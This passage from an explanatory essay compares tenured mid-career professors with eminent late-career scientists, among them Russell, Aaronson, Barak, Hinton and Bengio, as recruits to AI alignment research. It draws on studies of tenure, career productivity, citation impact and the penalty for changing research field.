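# Mid-career tenured researchers and eminent late-career scientists as recruits to AI alignment

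## The two kinds of recruit and what counts as a productive conversion

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and for years it was at the edge of computer science. Since the early 2010s, a handful of established scientists have moved into it from other subjects or other parts of AI, and the organisations that fund or carry out alignment research have tried to attract more. The recruits are roughly of two kinds: tenured mid-career professors who run research groups, and famous scientists near the end of their careers.

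The central difficulty in alignment is that somebody has to tell an AI system what to aim at. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) summarises the main points the Berkeley computer scientist made about this to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A designer could write the goal as a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, but it is unclear how to write one that never favours something unacceptable. The designer could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal, but someone must then define what triggers the reward, which raises the same problem. Russell also discussed verification, or checking that a design is safe before anyone builds it. Experts disagreed about whether anyone could formally specify the requirements a safe design must meet.

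Other questions are closer to existing fields. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on alignment at OpenAI. In *OpenAI!*, his blog post about the move, he asked how an agent could learn when one wrong query might be fatal, what would count as an explanation of a neural network's output, and whether a weak agent could check the work of a stronger one. The last question is close to Aaronson's own field, computational complexity theory, which studies, among other things, how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one.

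### Why alignment organisations want established scientists

Students are the natural recruits because they can enter a new field without giving up an earlier career. Russell's account from 2014 helps explain why the field also wanted professors. He told GiveWell that the people who worried about advanced AI had usually lacked strong technical credentials, and that some researchers still did not take the subject seriously. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, who would then spend a few years publishing a framework and getting some useful results. After that, government funders such as the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency, might pay for a full programme. He thought earlier funding was possible but unlikely.

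Established scientists are useful throughout a plan like this one because they have experience building research programmes and know how to win government grants. Government money did eventually arrive. Boaz Barak is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who now also works on alignment at OpenAI. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Barak, 2025) lists a 2023 National Science Foundation grant, shared with two colleagues, for theoretical work on the safety of generative AI.

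Russell also said that so few of his colleagues had moved into alignment because many took talk of risk as an attack on their field, and because working on long-term problems would take time away from their existing projects.

Recruiters are also motivated by reputation, since a famous scientist's name can benefit an employer even if the scientist solves nothing. Readers of Aaronson's blog had asked him what would induce him to work on alignment, and he replied that, more than money, he would need "an actual potentially-answerable technical question" on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson later named Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the company's Superalignment team, as central to recruiting him. Aaronson raised the worry that OpenAI wanted to be able to point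 to him. He conceded that he could not prove otherwise, though the staff's detailed engagement with the questions had impressed him, and he said that people would have to judge by his work.

### Defining the two kinds

Tenure is a permanent academic post. A university grants it after a trial period of several years, based largely on published research, and can afterwards dismiss the professor only for serious cause. Barak had tenure at Princeton less than five years after starting there, and Aaronson got it at MIT in his sixth year, according to his curriculum vitae (Aaronson, 2024). A tenured professor can change subject without risking the job, but grants and students are usually tied to the old subject.

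A mid-career tenured researcher is about 8 to 25 years past the PhD and has a permanent post and an active research group, meaning the students, postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the PhD) and staff whose work they direct. An eminent late-career scientist is 30 or more years past the PhD, owes their standing to a top prize or comparable fame, and may or may not still run a group. These definitions leave an important gap, since someone 27 years past the PhD fits neither.

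An established researcher counts as a convert if they move a substantial share of their working time to AI risk, whether the work is technical or public. Signing an open letter is not enough. More than 100 professors of AI signed the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, but signing took minutes and did not make all of them recruits.

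### Placing five recruits

Aaronson and Barak are easy to classify as mid-career recruits. Both finished their PhDs in 2004. Aaronson announced his move to OpenAI 18 years later, in June 2022, at age 41. Barak joined the company in January 2024, after 20 years. He may have turned to alignment a little earlier, since he spoke at an OpenAI workshop on alignment in February 2023 and won his safety grant that year, but 19 years would still make him mid-career.

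Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are pioneers of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing. Hinton wrote his doctoral thesis in 1977 and was publicly warning about AI by May 2023, about 46 years later. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after his conversion. Bengio earned his PhD in 1991, according to CIRANO, a Montreal research centre. His concern grew gradually 32 years later, during the winter and spring of 2023, as he writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

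Bengio's conversion is best dated to 2023, though the date is arguable. He says that before then he regarded loss of control over AI as a concern for the distant future and carried on with his research as usual. But he had already contributed to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and he led a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership from 2020 to 2022. Dating his conversion to 2017 would give 26 years and put him in the gap.

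Russell is harder to place. He received his PhD in 1986, as Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell* records; Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder that made him a senior fellow of its AI programme in 2022. His turn to AI risk has at least four possible dates:

- In 2013 he began to campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, after an email from Human Rights Watch, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*.
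- In February 2014 he had the conversation with GiveWell, by which time he held developed views on long-term risk.
- On a winter evening in 2014 he had an idea on the Paris Metro about how people should build AI, a scene that opens Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*.
- In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

These dates fall 27 to 30 years after Russell's PhD. On the earlier dates, he belongs to neither kind. On the last, he just reaches the late-career threshold, provided that his fame is comparable to a top prize. Arguably it is, since his textbook with Peter Norvig is used at 1,547 colleges and universities, according to a count on the book's own website that TIME cites. Russell had been curious about the long-term impact of AI much earlier, and ran a workshop on it in the late 1990s that left him with the impression that most of the field was not interested.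 Curiosity alone is not a conversion, but his earlier interest shows how arbitrary it can be to choose a single date.

Years since the PhD are also only one way to measure a career. A funder might care more about how many working years a recruit has left. The table counts these up to age 70, which is a convention, since North American professors often face no fixed retirement age.

| Recruit | PhD | Conversion | Years since PhD | Years until age 70 | Kind, by years since PhD |
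|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 1977 (thesis) | 2023 | 46 | none (he was 75) | eminent late-career |
| Bengio | 1991 | 2023 | 32 | 11 | eminent late-career |
| Russell | 1986 | 2013 to 2016 | 27 to 30 | 19 to 16 | on the line |
| Barak | 2004 | 2023 or 2024 | 19 or 20 | 21 or 20 | mid-career |
| Aaronson | 2004 | 2022 | 18 | 29 | mid-career |

Russell seems to have had about as many working years left in 2013 as Barak had in 2024. If the cutoff between the two kinds is 15 remaining years, Russell is a mid-career recruit. If it is 10, Bengio is one too, and Hinton is the only late-career scientist in the set. With two clear cases on each side, reclassifying one person can change the answer.

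Bengio is hard to classify because he is late-career by age but has the research group of a mid-career professor. CIRANO describes him as the supervisor of a large group of graduate students and postdocs, and Mila, the Montreal AI institute, has a long list of his students and collaborators. His record after conversion is therefore a useful test of whether technical output depends on having a group or on age. It should look more like a mid-career recruit's than Hinton's if the group is what matters, and like Hinton's if age is.

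### Four results of a conversion

A recruit can contribute to alignment through their own technical work, their group's work, the new people and money they draw in, and public advocacy. A conversion can be productive in one of these ways and produce nothing in the others.

The recruit's own technical work consists of papers, methods or tools that other researchers can test. Aaronson's move was mostly of this sort. He told a commenter on his blog that he would do complexity theory, continuous with the rest of his career, and would not write machine-learning code. He kept 30% of his time for running the Quantum Information Center in Texas and working with his students and postdocs. His curriculum vitae lists a dozen PhD students and more than a dozen postdocs since 2008, so much research capacity can stay in the old subject when only the professor moves.

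The group's work is what those students and postdocs do on alignment under the recruit's direction. Barak has kept his Harvard chair alongside his post at OpenAI, so he can still contribute in this way. Counting the group's papers can overstate the conversion's effect, because some of the students might have chosen alignment anyway. A fairer measure is the part of the group's alignment work that nobody would have done without the recruit.

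New people and money are harder to trace. Russell's centre brought in faculty from several universities, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that had about 30 employees in 2026. Influence on other scientists is harder still to trace. Bengio read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book on AI risk, *Human Compatible*, and says that it made him more aware of the danger but did not change his belief that AI research was on a good course. ChatGPT and GPT-4 later changed his mind. Russell may deserve some credit for Bengio's conversion, but how much is unknown. Influence also sometimes runs from the junior person to the senior one. Paul Christiano, whom Aaronson had taught as an undergraduate at MIT, left quantum computing for AI safety years before Aaronson did, and Aaronson describes himself as following his student.

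Public advocacy covers attempts to change policy or opinion through interviews, open letters, testimony and advice to governments. Russell told TIME that governments had become receptive to the case for safety because of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and similar statements by leading scientists.

Which kind of recruit is more productive depends on which of these results is meant. The comparison between the two kinds concerns technical output, which includes the recruit's own work, the additional work of the group, and any research that the new people and money go on to produce. Advocacy is better assessed separately, because there is no common unit for weighing a law against a method of checking a model's behaviour. A scientist who spends ten years advising governments has not failed at research, and might reduce the risk from AI by more than a colleague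 with a dozen good papers.

### Two claims and a small sample

The productivity claim is that mid-career tenured recruits produce more technical work on alignment than eminent late-career recruits do. The advocacy claim is that late-career recruits more often become public advocates, which could mean more often than mid-career recruits do, or more often than they themselves take up technical work. If every late-career recruit did both technical work and advocacy, and no mid-career recruit did any advocacy, late-career recruits would be more likely than mid-career recruits to become advocates, but no more likely to do advocacy than technical work.

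Five people are too few to settle either claim, and these five chose to move, at times that suited them. Aaronson admits that he stayed away from the subject until systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text and image generators, let him justify it to critics. Professors who doubted they had anything to offer presumably didn't move. The five therefore probably got better results than a funder would get from professors it had to persuade.

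Publicity also biases the sample in favour of the advocacy claim. Newspapers report a Turing Award winner's warning about AI, but rarely that a professor has moved three students on to an alignment problem, or that another tried the field for a year and went back. Late-career advocates are therefore easier to find than researchers of any age doing quiet technical work. Much of the public information about these five also comes from their own blogs, interviews and CVs.

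The recruits have also had very different amounts of time to produce work. By October 2026 Russell had spent about thirteen years on AI risk and Barak fewer than three at OpenAI, so a comparison of their total output would mostly reflect who started first. Studies of scientific careers are a better guide to how output changes with age, tenure and the research group, because they cover far more people and can follow them for decades. However, hardly any of the scientists in them moved into alignment.

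## How research output changes with tenure, age and the research group

The case for recruiting tenured mid-career researchers rests partly on the idea that they are at the height of their output. This is roughly true for the number of papers in fields that rely on laboratories or large teams, as much of computer science does. It is less true in mathematics, and it is false for highly cited papers, which American professors tend to write before they get tenure. When a whole research group takes up a new subject, the professor's own papers are also only part of what changes.

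### Papers before and after tenure

Tenure could raise or lower a professor's output. A job for life removes much of the pressure to publish. But universities give tenure only to people who have already published a lot, and these people may keep publishing because their grants and reputation still depend on new work. Tenure might also change what professors work on, because a failed project no longer puts their job at risk.

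Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested these ideas in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*. From a census of about 314,000 faculty at American universities that award PhDs, they selected 12,611 people in 15 disciplines who rose from assistant to associate professor between 2012 and 2015. American academics usually get tenure with this promotion. The study followed each person's papers from five years before the promotion to five years after it.

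On average, the number of papers per year climbed steeply until the year before tenure, then levelled off close to its peak. The climb ended at tenure whether professors got it 6 or 14 years after the PhD, so age alone can't explain the change. Tripodi and colleagues also found that output changed smoothly among people who had graduated from similar PhD programmes in the same years but gone to work in Europe or for American government agencies.

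This average combines five disciplines in which output fell after tenure (mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science) and ten in which it held up. Tripodi and colleagues link the difference to the laboratory model, in which a professor raises grants and works in a large team with PhD students and postdocs. The ten disciplines have larger teams, and more of their papers include an author who is new to publishing. Their output also holds up when only papers with the professor as last author are counted. That position usually goes to the head of the group, so the steady output doesn't come only from minor roles in other people's projects.

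Computer science is one of the ten disciplines in which output holds up. However, Aaronson and Barak are both theorists, and theoretical computer science resembles mathematics in that teams are often small and proofs need no laboratory. Tripodi and colleagues also sorted professors into 170 narrower subfields by typical team size, and found the same split between large-team and small-team subfields. Theorists may therefore follow the pattern in mathematics more closely than the pattern in computer science as a whole.

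Hardly any professors stopped publishing after tenure, and in the laboratory disciplines most published more papers per year after tenure than before. The five years before tenure include the slow first years of the job, which makes this increase less impressive. The gap between the most and least prolific professors was narrowest in the year before tenure and widened afterwards. Tenure alone is therefore a weak guide to how much a particular professor will produce, and a recruiter would learn more from the professor's recent papers.

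### Fewer hits and more new topics

The number of papers is a crude measure, so Tripodi and colleagues also counted hit papers (those in the top 5% by citations for their field and year). Both the share and the number of hits generally fell after tenure. Professors' most-cited papers from the eleven years came before tenure more often than chance would predict. The same was true of papers on which the professor was last author, so help from a former PhD supervisor doesn't explain the pattern.

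A recruiter who wanted people at their peak for highly cited work would therefore approach assistant professors. But changing subject is riskiest for them, because a tenure committee will soon judge them on their record in the old one. Tenured professors are a little past this peak but much freer to change subject.

Professors do use some of that freedom. Tripodi and colleagues studied the 8,963 professors who had published at least five papers both before and after tenure. They linked any two of a professor's papers that cited some of the same work, and treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic. In the five years after tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped an old one, but almost none dropped all their old topics. Without the papers on new topics, output would fall after tenure in every discipline, including the laboratory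 ones.

Papers also became slightly more novel after tenure by a separate measure, based on unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references. A paper written after tenure was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel than one the same professor wrote before, allowing for differences between subfields. Tripodi says in Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an account of the research for general readers, that people need some security to explore riskier directions. He and his coauthors caution that the pattern doesn't prove that tenure causes the shift.

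The topic results are mildly encouraging for alignment. About 5,000 of the professors started a new topic after tenure, and their papers on it were more likely to become hits than their papers continuing an old one. This can be true even if there is a pivot penalty, meaning that a paper's expected impact falls as its subject moves further from its author's earlier work. A new topic in this study may be quite close to the old one, and papers that share no references with the professor's other work don't count as a topic. If a professor tried something distant and gave up after one paper, the results would probably not include that attempt. The study also compares new topics with old ones continued after tenure, when the returns from the old ones may already be falling.

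After tenure, researchers usually add a new subject while keeping an old one. Complete switches seem to be so rare that the study provides little evidence about how they turn out.

The study also ends too early to settle the comparison with late-career scientists. Most American professors in the sample got tenure 6 to 14 years after the PhD, so the five years of follow-up end 11 to 19 years after it. In one check, Tripodi and colleagues followed some of them for up to eight years after tenure and still found the break at tenure. Aaronson and Barak were already near the end of the 11-to-19-year range when they turned to alignment, and Hinton and Bengio were far beyond it.

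### Output over a whole career

The traditional view is that scientists' output rises quickly when they are young and then declines slowly. It goes back at least to a 1953 book by Harvey Lehman, who pooled the work of many scientists, artists and writers. Pooling can mislead because the average curve may resemble few individual careers.

In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2017), Way, Morgan and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the yearly output of each of more than 2,000 computer science faculty in the United States and Canada. Only about 20% showed early growth followed by a slow decline, according to the summary in Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro's *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023). Almost half had output that rose, fell or stayed level throughout. This is the most relevant long-run evidence for alignment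 because it covers computer science, and it gives little support to the idea that a computer scientist must be in decline by a certain age.

Sunahara and colleagues argued that two straight lines can't capture more complicated careers. They grouped the careers of 8,493 Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines by shape, without deciding in advance which shapes to look for. All the researchers held a competitive national fellowship and had worked for at least ten years since the PhD. Scientists in general publish more than they used to, which would make older scientists' recent years look better than they were, so the team first corrected each person's output for the trend in their discipline.

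Output had a single peak in 39% of the Brazilian careers and was still rising in another 35%. The rest were level, falling, U-shaped or multi-peaked. The single-peak figure is higher than the 20% in computer science partly because it includes peaks at any stage, while the traditional curve requires an early one. Most of the Brazilian peaks came around mid-career.

Sunahara and colleagues also found that 65% of researchers with careers longer than 24 years had a single peak in output and 19% were still rising, compared with 27% and 45% of younger researchers. In the senior researchers' first 14 years, rising careers were almost as common as they are among younger researchers today, but few of those careers kept rising and most of the others eventually peaked. Many mid-career scientists whose output is growing now can probably expect it to peak too.

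This is the best support for the premise that mid-career researchers are at their peak. In a 30-year career, a peak at the midpoint comes about 15 years after the PhD, well within the mid-career range. But the study compares each researcher only with their own average, so a scientist who has fallen from 20 papers a year to 12 counts as declining, even though they still publish more than a colleague who has risen from 3 to 6. The sample also probably understates decline, since researchers whose output collapsed may have lost the fellowship.

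### When the best paper comes

Most scientists' top papers come in the first 20 years of their careers, so their later output might matter less. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to explain this early timing by studying 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years.

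Their main test kept the publication dates of each physicist's papers but shuffled the citation counts among them. If physicists became less able to write highly cited papers as they aged, the most-cited papers would come earlier in the real careers than in the shuffled ones. The timing looked the same in both. The most-cited papers come early mainly because these physicists wrote most of their papers early in their careers.

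A scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they write, from the first to the last. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. They found that it also held in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience, but they did not test computer science.

The rule can be used to compare recruits. Suppose two scientists will each write 200 papers in their careers. The first has written 60, so the chance that their best paper is still to come is 140/200, or 70%. The second has written 180, so the chance is 20/200, or 10%. Under the rule, age matters only because older scientists usually have fewer papers left to write. If the second scientist had a large group and wrote 100 more papers instead of 20, the total would be 280 and the chance would rise to 100/280, or about 36%.

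The main objection comes from Tripodi and colleagues, who repeated the test on their tenured American professors and found that the most-cited paper came earlier than the rule predicts. The rule held in every comparison group, including the wider population of scientists, of whom the professors made up 0.6%. Competing for tenure seems to draw out unusually good work. For a professor at an American university, then, 70% is probably too high, though it is unclear by how much because Tripodi and colleagues couldn't observe the later decades of these careers.

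Even where it holds, the rule compares a scientist's papers only with each other. To compare scientists, Sinatra and colleagues built a model with one equation:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, p is the potential of the project and Q is a personal factor. Each new project draws p at random from a distribution shared by all scientists, so p represents luck. Q measures how well a particular scientist typically turns a project's potential into citations. Researchers can estimate it by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the average logarithm of p, and exponentiating the result. The logarithms stop one very successful paper from dominating the estimate.

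Sinatra and colleagues describe three physicists with about 100 papers each and Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. With the model's estimate for p, a typical paper by the first would get about 25 citations, by the second about 8 and by the third about 4. Luck still matters more than the differences between most scientists. A project one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times the citations, while a scientist one standard deviation better than average gets about 1.6 times.

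Q also seems to be stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately for the first and second halves of the work of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce. This is good news for anyone recruiting late-career scientists, because it suggests that a long career reduces the number of papers they have left to write more than it reduces their ability.

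The table combines the rule with the model for three scientists, each with a Q of 3.31. The last column, calculated from the published parameters, shows how many citations each scientist's best remaining paper would typically get.

| Papers written | Papers still to come | Chance that the best is still to come | Citations to the best remaining paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 70% | about 100 |
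| 180 | 20 | 10% | about 50 |
| 180 | 100 | 36% | about 90 |

The scientist with 140 papers left has seven times as many as the one with 20, but the best of the 140 gets only about twice as many citations as the best of the 20. A late-career scientist with twice the Q would make up the difference. It is quite possible for a famous scientist to have a Q that high, since Sinatra and colleagues found that ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

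A mid-career recruit's advantage in remaining papers matters much more if alignment needs a lot of solid work on many problems than if it needs a few outstanding ideas. In the latter case, a brilliant scientist with 20 papers left could contribute as much as a good one with 140.

All of this assumes that scientists keep the same Q when they change field. Sinatra and colleagues measured Q mostly within physics, and they don't know what determines it. Scientists who move to alignment will keep their Q if it reflects general skill and judgement, but may lose part of it if it reflects long familiarity with one subject, a good institution or a strong group.

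### How a research group multiplies a change of subject

A scientist working alone can give alignment only their own time, while the head of a research group can also give it the time of students and postdocs, though this takes several steps.

The group leader must first choose a topic for students, which is harder than choosing one for their own research because students need a problem likely to yield papers within a few years. One possibility is how to test whether a weak AI system can check a stronger one, which is more specific than a general worry about AI. The leader must then find funding, because a grant for quantum computing or computer vision may allow some freedom but usually won't pay for a whole group to work on something else.

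Next, the group recruits new students, who choose a supervisor partly by topic. A professor known for alignment will therefore attract people who want to work on it, including some who would have done so anyway. The students then write papers, generally with the group's leader as a coauthor. Studies of tenure and age measure the leader's publication record, which doesn't reflect the group's extra labour until these papers are written.

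After graduating, some students become professors and recruit students of their own, so converting one supervisor to alignment could matter for decades. But graduates don't always keep their supervisor's topic, and may take up one the supervisor never chose. Hinton trained Sutskever in deep learning, and Sutskever was helping to recruit Aaronson to alignment about a year before Hinton's public warnings.

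A scientist can also build a new group late in their career, as Bengio did with LawZero. But a mid-career professor usually already has students, funding and a recruitment pipeline, and only needs to redirect them to alignment.

### What delays the group and what breaks it up

Redirecting a research group takes years, mainly because its students have already started on something else. Someone three years into a PhD on quantum algorithms would be unwise to start over. Suppose a professor has ten PhD students who each stay for five years, so that two leave and two arrive every year. If the professor switches to alignment and assigns every new student to it, two students work on it in the first year, four in the second, and all ten in the fifth. Over those five years, the group spends 30 of its 50 student-years on alignment.

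If the professor instead needs two years to win a suitable grant, and has to put new students on the old subject until then, alignment gets only 12 student-years in the first five years, less than half as many. These figures are illustrative, and first-year students or postdocs could switch sooner. But a two-year delay that hardly matters over a whole career could matter a great deal if advanced AI arrives soon.

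Some indirect evidence suggests that existing grants keep research on its old course for several years. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the coauthors of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active. The coauthors' output fell, but the loss became statistically significant only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a typical grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, lasts three to five years, so coauthors may not feel the loss until they apply for the next one. They also suggest that coauthors take time to use up a dead colleague's last ideas. A scientist's switch to alignment is a much gentler change than a death, but the group still has to wait for its existing grants to end.

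A group can also lose its leader to a company, and in AI this is a serious risk because companies pay much more. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records from 2001 to 2021. Over the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the share of AI academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Tenured professors probably leave less often than these figures suggest, because the sample includes PhD students, and young researchers are the most likely to leave.

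Academics who leave for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with similar academics who moved to another university, so that both groups had the disruption of a new job. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year relative to the others. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was down by 30 percentage points, while their patents rose more than sixfold.

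A fall of this size would cancel much of the benefit of recruiting researchers to alignment at the height of their output. But it may overstate the loss, because a company's alignment researchers can work on its most advanced models before release and might make those models safer without publishing how. Other researchers can't test or build on unpublished work, though. Akcigit and colleagues argue that universities are well placed to do long-term research on alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons, but they don't test this claim with their data.

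The 64% also covers only the person who leaves. When the leader of a group goes, nobody recruits the next students to the topic or applies for the next grant, and the current students need another supervisor. Sometimes a few of those students leave too. In 2013 Hinton sold a startup to Google, moved there with two of his graduate students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, and became an emeritus professor at Toronto. He turned to AI risk ten years later, long after he had left full-time university work.

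Aaronson and Barak both compromised by choosing some version of a part-time post. Among AI academics, the share holding more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and Akcigit and colleagues think the true figures are higher because their data leave out consulting. A professor with two jobs can still supervise students and apply for grants, but has less time for the students.

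A scientist who changes subject also leaves colleagues behind. In the star-death study, coauthors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% after the star died and never recovered. The coauthors were faculty members themselves, and most weren't working with the star at the time of the death. On average, they had last written a paper with the star about nine years earlier. The loss was larger for those whose research was closest to the star's. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that it came from losing access to grants, and concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

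Each star had 47 coauthors on average, so a loss of 5% to 8% per coauthor adds up to the entire output of two to four coauthors. A prominent scientist's influence on colleagues may therefore add about as much research as a small group produces. This favors recruiting prominent scientists of any age, but their ideas help people who work on closely related problems. A scientist who has just moved to alignment still has their closest colleagues in the old field, and building a similar circle in alignment could take years.

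## What researchers lose when they change field

Scientists who change field lose their nearby colleagues. They also know the new literature less well than specialists do, and reviewers may never have heard of them. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured the combined effect across most of science and found that papers far from a scientist's recent work are much less likely to become hits. This is true of young and old scientists alike, so it matters for both mid-career and late-career recruits. Whether it matters more for late-career recruits depends on whether one counts what the scientist gives up or what the new field gets.

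### How to measure a change of field

Hill and colleagues compared the journals that a new paper cites with those its author cited over the previous three years. Their measure, pivot size, runs from 0 to 1:

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a lists how many times the author's recent papers cited each journal, and b gives the same counts for the new paper. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when they contain the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no journal in common.

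Suppose an author's recent papers cite a physics journal 40 times and a computing journal 30 times, and a new paper cites only the computing journal, 10 times. The products of the matching counts add up to 40 × 0 + 30 × 10 = 300. The two lists of counts have lengths √(40² + 30²) = 50 and 10, so the cosine similarity is 300/500 = 0.6 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The pivot size would be 0 if the new paper had cited the physics journal 4 times and the computing journal 3 times, because the proportions would match the earlier papers. It would be 1 if the new paper cited only the computing journal and the author had never cited that journal before.

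Hill and colleagues give three examples from 2020. A researcher who had studied the MERS coronavirus in camels published a method for isolating the virus that causes COVID-19 (a pivot size of 0.18). Another moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine (0.51). A third, who had worked mainly on the statistics of urban crime, wrote about forecasting the spread of COVID-19 (0.95). The last figure is probably too high, since someone who models crime can use some of the same mathematics on an epidemic.

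### The size of the penalty

The main sample contained 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. By definition, 5% of all papers are hits. Papers with the smallest pivots, meaning those closest to their authors' earlier work, became hits 7.4% of the time and those with the largest 2.2% of the time, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* On average, the closest papers also got about 30% more citations than the mean for their field and year, and the most distant got about 55% fewer.

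These figures leave out work that no journal accepted, so Hill and colleagues followed about a million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots were formally published within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were. If the same proportion held in the main sample, work with the largest pivots would have produced a hit only about 1.5% of the time.

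Part of the gap arises because researchers who make large pivots differ from those who don't. For example, researchers who are struggling in their own field may be more willing to leave it. The gap shrank when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. Physics World reports 2.1% more hits for small pivots and 1.8% fewer for large ones. These must be percentage points, because the paper's supplement shows the hit rate falling by about 4 percentage points between the smallest and largest pivots, which matches the sum of the two figures. A researcher with an average hit rate of 5% would therefore get a hit about 7% of the time when staying close to earlier work and about 3% after a large pivot.

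Journals rejecting unfamiliar authors can't fully explain this within-person effect, since about three-quarters of it remained among papers that the same person published in the same journal.

Researchers also choose when to pivot, and may do so when their old line of work is becoming less productive. Hill and colleagues therefore studied scientists who had an outside reason to pivot, because work they had cited was retracted. They followed scientists who had cited any of 13,455 retracted papers, excluding those who wrote the retracted papers. Compared with similar scientists who had cited other papers in the same journals, those who had cited a retracted paper at least twice increased their average pivot size by 0.037 after the retraction, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

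The evidence from retractions is the best evidence that changing direction causes at least some of the fall. But it is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because scaling it up to a full pivot implies a drop of 19 percentage points, which is more than most researchers have to lose. Being forced to move may be worse than choosing to, and a retraction can damage a scientist's work in other ways. Alignment recruits usually move by choice, so the within-person figure of about 4 points is probably closer to what they face.

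### When the new topic is urgent

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest precedent for scientists moving into a subject in large numbers because they thought it mattered. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The papers were too recent to have many citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often its journal's earlier papers had become hits.

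COVID-19 papers did better than other papers on average, but this advantage shrank as pivot size grew and mostly disappeared for large pivots. Still, larger pivots were associated with lower impact in fewer fields for COVID-19 papers (about 60%) than for other papers (about 90%). Some of this difference may be noise, because many fields had few COVID-19 papers.

In more than 80% of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 had longer careers and more successful earlier work, on average, than those who wrote on other subjects. An urgent problem can evidently attract established scientists. The COVID-19 researchers had about 1.5 more coauthors per paper than usual, and they often worked with new coauthors. Papers by large teams and by teams with new coauthors tended to have more impact, but the penalty for changing field remained in both groups.

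Alignment recruits can therefore expect some reward for choosing an important subject, but it may not make up for what they lose in a large change of field. The comparison with COVID-19 research may overstate that reward, because journals were eager for papers on COVID-19 in 2020, whereas some researchers still didn't take alignment seriously when Russell spoke to GiveWell in 2014.

### Whether the penalty grows with age

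Hill and colleagues report that the penalty becomes steeper by 1.6% for each year of a career. If this compounded like interest, the penalty would be 49% steeper after 25 years. But the supplement makes clear that the increase is additive, which gives 41%. The equation, fitted to papers from 2010, is:

hit rate = 0.102 − 0.0644p + 0.00102t − 0.00105pt

Here p is the pivot size and t is the number of years since the author's first publication, which usually comes a little before the PhD. The 1.6% is 0.00105 divided by 0.0644, the penalty at the start of a career. The table uses the equation to compare three career stages. Its last row is the least certain because the equation assumes that the trend stays linear.

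| Years since first publication | Hit rate with no pivot | Hit rate with a full pivot | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 3.8% | 6.4 |
| 25 | 12.8% | 3.7% | 9.1 |
| 45 | 14.8% | 3.6% | 11.2 |

The hit rate after a full pivot hardly changes with age. The penalty for pivoting is steeper for senior scientists because they do better than junior scientists when both stay close to their earlier work. This may help explain why few senior scientists move. But for a funder who cares only about alignment, each paper by a newcomer has roughly the same chance of being a hit, whatever the newcomer's age. Late-career recruits are then at a disadvantage mainly because they have time to write fewer papers.

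Even the steeper penalty may partly reflect who is still publishing after 25 years, since less successful researchers tend to drop out. Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person within three career stages, using only researchers who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. A full pivot lowered the hit rate by about 5 percentage points in the first three years after the first publication, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points from year ten onwards. The differences between these figures are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign here that the penalty grows with age.

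Changing field may carry a penalty even before a research career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that people who apply for a PhD outside their previous discipline are disadvantaged in admissions. Those who enrol are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Most of these applicants have no reputation or professional network to lose, so at least part of the penalty must come from something else, such as a lack of training in the new field.

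### Evidence that changing topic can pay

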